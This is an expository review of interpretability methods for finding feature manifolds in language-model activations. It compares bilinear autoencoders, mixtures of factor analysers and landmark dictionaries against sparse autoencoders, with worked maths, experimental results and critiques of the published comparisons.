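On a circle of radius ρ around the origin, x₁² + x₂² equals ρ² at every angle. When the weekdays lie on such a circle, one quadratic latent can therefore detect that a weekday is present, which a single ReLU latent can't do. But the value is the same for Monday and Thursday, so it shows how strongly the weekday feature is present but not which day it is.

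Dooms and colleagues also prove that squared latents are much more selective than ordinary ones. For random points on a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, (w·x)² exceeds ½ only about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·x does. This comparison is misleading because it holds the two latents to different thresholds on w·x. The squared latent exceeds ½ only when |w·x| is above 0.71. An ordinary latent with its threshold at 0.71 would be active half as often as the squared one, because it responds only to positive values of w·x.

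### Rebuilding products instead of activations

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of all products of two coordinates of x, rather than x itself. For x = (3, 1), the table has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1).

The table makes quadratic latents simple to handle, because each one is just a weighted sum of its entries. Let Wᵢ be the table of weights for latent i. The encoder multiplies each entry of xxᵀ by the matching entry of Wᵢ and adds up the results to get zᵢ. The decoder uses the same weights to rebuild the table as

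z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …

An activation with 1,024 coordinates has a table of more than a million entries, which would make training expensive. But the squared error can be written without the table, as

Σ zᵢzⱼKᵢⱼ − 2Σ zᵢ² + ‖x‖⁴,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents and Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ. The numbers Kᵢⱼ depend only on the weights.

The sparsity penalty also differs from an SAE's. It compares one latent's values across a batch of tokens and is lowest when a few tokens account for nearly all of the latent's activity. Halving all the values leaves the penalty unchanged, so the autoencoder can't reduce it by shrinking them, as it could with an L1 penalty. Nothing limits how many latents are active at one token.

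One drawback of working with products is that x and −x have the same table, so the sign of the activation is lost. January and July lie opposite each other on an ideal month circle, so a latent confined to the circle's plane has the same value for both. Other latents can still distinguish them through products of the circle's coordinates with those of other features. Dooms and colleagues consider it an advantage that w and −w count as one concept. But in Prieto and colleagues' experiment with twelve artificial features, opposite directions stored different features, which a squared latent would merge.

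Another cost is that sums of features don't remain simple sums. If x = a + b, then

xxᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ,

and the last two terms belong to the pair rather than to either feature. When four perpendicular features are active with equal strength, the terms for single features account for only a quarter of the table's squared size. An autoencoder that had learned every feature separately would still miss the other three-quarters. The additive mixture of manifolds therefore doesn't lead naturally to one quadratic latent per manifold.

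One latent with two dimensions can identify a circle's plane but can't reconstruct a point's position on the circle, though Dooms and colleagues say that such a latent can capture a circle. The latent x₁² + x₂² contributes the same table for every day, which accounts for half the squared size of that day's 2 × 2 table in the circle's plane. Reconstructing the rest takes two more latents, because a symmetric 2 × 2 table has three independent entries.

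Finally, reconstruction errors are on a different scale. If an SAE's error is a share s of the squared length of x, and its reconstruction has about the right length, then

error on xxᵀ ≈ 2s.

An SAE that misses 10% of x thus misses about 20% of xxᵀ. Dooms and colleagues use an exact version of this formula to convert the SAE's error before comparing. The conversion can't be done in reverse, because the rebuilt table is usually not the product table of any single vector. This also makes it harder to test a bilinear autoencoder by putting its reconstruction back into the language model.

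### Finding the subspace from the weights

Dooms and colleagues compare three latent designs. An atomic latent uses one product of two projections, (l·x)(r·x), which is a square when l and r are the same direction. A composite latent mixes several products from a shared stock of 16,384. Only 0.1% of the mixing weights can be nonzero, which leaves about 16 per latent on average, though some latents can use more. A quadratic latent, in the narrow sense, can mix all 16,384 products.

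A composite latent can contain many products and still depend on only a few dimensions. Take

z = x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ + x₂)².

Its table of weights has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The eigenvectors of this table point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. If u and v are the projections of x onto these two directions, scaled to length one, then

z = 3u² + v².

The calculation has reduced the three squares to two, along perpendicular axes. In 1,024 dimensions, the same calculation ranks directions by how much they affect a latent's value. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value span the subspace in which to plot the manifold.

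This step requires no text and no run of the language model, whereas Engels and colleagues had to group SAE latents and then decode a large sample of activations to see what each group spanned. The weights give the axes of the plot, but researchers still need activations to plot the points and see whether they form a curve. Projecting the activations onto the eigenvectors restores the sign and position that the latent's value leaves out.

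### Experiments on small language models

Dooms and colleagues trained the three designs, each with 8,192 latents, on activations from every second layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small open language model, using about eight million tokens of web text. Quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by composite and atomic ones. At most layers, the bilinear autoencoders also had a lower error on xxᵀ than a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. The results for Gemma 3 1B were similar. All methods reconstructed activations much worse in Llama 3.2 1B, which they attribute to using autoencoders of the same size on activations twice as wide.

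The order of the three designs isn't surprising, since a composite latent can do everything an atomic one can, and a quadratic latent can do everything a composite one can. Dooms and colleagues take the gap between composite and quadratic latents as evidence that manifolds bend through many dimensions, but the extra freedom of quadratic latents would probably lower the error anyway. The comparison with the SAE isn't at equal sparsity, because only the SAE had a fixed number of active latents. The SAE was also trained to reconstruct x, not xxᵀ.

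At layer 18, five dimensions account for most of the weight in most composite latents, while quadratic latents spread over many more. The low dimension of the composite latents therefore comes partly from the limit on mixing weights. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that this structure appears only when training requires it.

For a closer look, they trained a composite autoencoder on layer 18 for eight times as long and put plots of all its latents online. Each plot shows the activations along the latent's three leading eigenvectors. These are some of the examples they chose:

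| Latent | What it responds to | Arrangement of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 6885 | Particular years | Separate lines |
| 1972 | References to the United States | Clusters, including one for each token in "U.S." |
| 2753 | The word "drug" | Between coffee, smoking and alcohol |
| 384 | "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici | Between "of" in names such as Joan of Arc and unrelated uses of "de" |
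| 190 | The word "for" | Positive values for "for example", negative for other uses |
| 3021 | The word "in" | Divided by whether a time or a place follows |

None of these examples is a closed loop or an ordered curve like those for weekdays and character counts. The year latent shows several straight lines, with no sign of the helix that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The examples are better evidence that a latent can span several dimensions than that these dimensions contain smooth manifolds. Of six latents chosen without regard to appearance, two were mostly linear and the other four looked more like clusters. The plots also over-represent points far from the origin, which makes structure easier to see but obscures how common such points are.

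Dooms and colleagues then tested whether the sparsity penalty affects what the autoencoder learns. When they changed only the penalty's weight, individual latents agreed by just 15–50%, while the overall structure they spanned agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern across random seeds. Some of the agreement is probably unavoidable, since all the autoencoders have to reconstruct the largest patterns in the same products. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions on the latents to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the subspaces affect the model's output.

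### Mixtures of local regions

A mixture model describes data as coming from many overlapping clouds of points. In a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), each cloud is thick in a few directions and thin in all others. Ghahramani and Hinton introduced the method in 1996, and *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models.

The inputs are ordinary residual-stream activations. Region k has a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ whose ten columns are its local directions, and an activation from that region has the form

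x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where z contains ten local coordinates. Training adjusts the centres, the directions and the noise level to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

To assign an activation, the method calculates how probable x is under each region. If πₖ is the overall share of activations in region k and pₖ(x) is the density of that region at x, the region's responsibility is

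Rₖ(x) = πₖpₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(x).

The regions' responsibilities for a point add up to 1. A region with a long local direction can have the largest responsibility for a point far from its centre along that direction, even if another centre is closer.

Next, the method estimates the local coordinates. With one local direction of length w and a noise variance of ψ, an activation at distance t from the centre along that direction has the coordinate wt/(w² + ψ). If w = 2, ψ = 1 and t = 5, the coordinate is 2, which accounts for a distance of 4. The model treats the remaining 1 as noise. The decoder then combines the regions as

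x̂ = Σₖ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ),

where ẑₖ is the list of estimated coordinates in region k.

Local coordinates reduce the error in approximating a circle. Twelve evenly spaced regions with one local direction each can replace every 30° arc with a short straight segment. The mean squared error is about 0.0001, compared with 0.023 for the shattered code with twelve latents, which can adjust only a length within each arc. However, the regions still divide the circle into twelve pieces that a researcher has to put back together.

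Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on 100 million activations from The Pile, using two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated uses in sport from uses in politics. Others were broad, such as one for film and book genres. In Gemma, larger mixtures had mostly narrow regions, while in Llama most regions stayed broad.

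Related regions often lie next to one another. A language model compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour, but only 20% with all three. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues conclude that one concept may need several regions, which then have to be grouped, as SAE features do. They search for groups by linking regions whose centres are close together.

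The researchers then tested whether the regions isolate information that the models use. They trained a mask to select the centres and local directions that best matched a known variable, then measured how accurately they could control the model's answers by intervening on those centres and directions. Scores are percentages, with Gemma first and Llama second.

| Variable | SAE | PCA | MFA | Direction search with labels |
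|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 / 70.6 | 70.0 / 74.0 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 / 56.8 | 56.0 / 57.0 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 / 57.6 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Position of the correct answer | 64.9 / 65.6 | 77.9 / 74.3 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

MFA did better than the SAE on every variable, but PCA beat MFA on answer position in Llama. The mixtures for this test were trained on the benchmark's own prompts, which probably helped them against SAEs trained on general text. In a follow-up on Gemma, using the centres without the local directions hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The centres give only the region an activation falls in, which was enough to identify a continent, but answer position also depended on where the activation lay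 within that region.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way towards a centre. On Gemma, the median score for combining the intended concept with fluent text was roughly double that of SAE latents. On Llama it was about a third higher, although results were worse at one of the two layers than at the other. Prompting and a steering method trained on labels both did better than MFA. Moving all the way to a centre replaces the entire activation, including any information about the earlier text, but the test prompt was only "I think that", so there was little such information to lose.

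Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition people could interpret, weighted by size, and found 96% for MFA and 29% for SAEs. This comparison favours MFA more strongly than it should. An MFA decomposition has only two parts, a centre and an offset. Annotators judged the offset by whether similar examples lay nearby, whereas an SAE latent counted as interpretable only if its automatic description fitted the context.

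### Dictionaries of points

A mixture with no local directions would describe each activation by its nearest centres alone. Bhalla and colleagues analyse a general version of this idea, in which the entries of a dictionary are points, or landmarks, instead of directions. The reconstruction is a weighted average

x̂ = z₁P₁ + z₂P₂ + …,

where the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. SpaDE, the design by Hindupur and colleagues that measures distances to learned points, belongs to this type.

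Linking neighbouring landmarks recovers the shape of a single curve if every landmark lies close to the curve and every point on the curve has a landmark nearby. For example, twelve landmarks on a circle link into a closed ring. If the dictionary also contains landmarks for a second curve far away, they form a separate ring, so we can find manifolds by finding connected groups of landmarks.

This scales poorly when activations are sums of points from several manifolds. Suppose two circles of radius 1 lie in perpendicular planes, both are always active, and each has ten positions. An activation is then one of 10 × 10 = 100 sums. A dictionary with one landmark per sum needs 100, while separate lists for the two circles would need only 20 landmarks in total. With three circles, the numbers are 1,000 and 30.

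The 100 landmarks don't lie near either circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove this for any two manifolds M₁ and M₂ in perpendicular subspaces, as long as M₂ doesn't pass through the origin. If the landmarks cover the combined manifold to within ε, every landmark P satisfies

distance from P to M₁ ≥ (smallest distance from the origin to M₂) − ε.

The proof uses one projection. Let P = m₁ + m₂ + r, where m₁ and m₂ are points on the two manifolds and r is an error no longer than ε. Subtracting any point of M₁ from P and projecting the result onto the subspace of M₂ removes everything from M₁ and leaves m₂ plus part of r. This remaining vector has length at least ‖m₂‖ − ε. A projection can't lengthen a vector, so P is at least ‖m₂‖ − ε away from every point of M₁. In the example, a landmark exactly at a sum m₁ + m₂ is at distance 1 from both circles.

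Averaging landmarks doesn't separate the circles either. The midpoint between m₁ + m₂ and m₁′ + m₂′ is the sum of two midpoints, one between m₁ and m₁′ and the other between m₂ and m₂′, and each lies on a chord inside its own circle.

However, the lemma assumes that the landmarks lie on the combined manifold, and a dictionary of points can reconstruct the sums without meeting that condition. For example, if the ten landmarks for each circle are at distance 2 from the origin, giving a weight of ½ to 2m₁ and ½ to 2m₂ produces m₁ + m₂ exactly, so 20 landmarks are enough for all 100 sums. An extra landmark at the origin would handle activations that contain only one of the circles. Such landmarks work more like directions than like examples of real activations, and nothing guarantees that training would find them. In the tests by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about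 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the ordinary SAEs.

As another remedy, Bhalla and colleagues suggest dividing the landmarks into groups and making the weights in each group add up to 1. In the example, each circle would have its own group of ten, and the decoder would add the two averages.

### How far the objection reaches mixtures

MFA also combines its regions by averaging, since the responsibilities add up to 1. Unlike an SAE, which adds latents, it can't add the weekday from one region to the month from another. But the lemma doesn't apply directly to MFA, because the centres don't have to lie on the combined manifold and the local coordinates can represent a second feature.

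With the two circles, ten regions could each cover one position on the first circle. If all positions on the second circle are equally common, its contributions cancel out in the average, so the ten centres lie almost on the first circle. Each region can then use three local directions, one along the first circle and two for the plane of the second, so ten regions can replace 100 landmarks.

The model still represents the second circle poorly as a feature. The circle's plane is part of the local coordinates in all ten regions, but nothing in the model connects these ten sets of coordinates. Factor analysis also can't determine which axes to use within a region, because rotating the local directions leaves the probabilities unchanged. A researcher would therefore have to separate the second circle from the first inside each region and then match the results across regions. Ten local directions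 could also cover only one stretch of the first circle and four other complete circles, while a real activation may contain many more features.

The measurements fit this account. MFA explained only about 55% of the variance in the same Llama activations, less than SpaDE. In the artificial tests by Fel and colleagues, the published version of MFA shattered or collapsed the shapes, but adding the regions' subspaces together removed most of the loss. This suggests that the loss came mainly from averaging regions, not from using local subspaces.

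The published version of SMixAE, the other method with multi-dimensional units in that test, also distorted the shapes. SMixAE did better when Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and selected units by their norm. Both changes make it more like a block-sparse autoencoder, so the improvement supports those two design choices more than it supports SMixAE.
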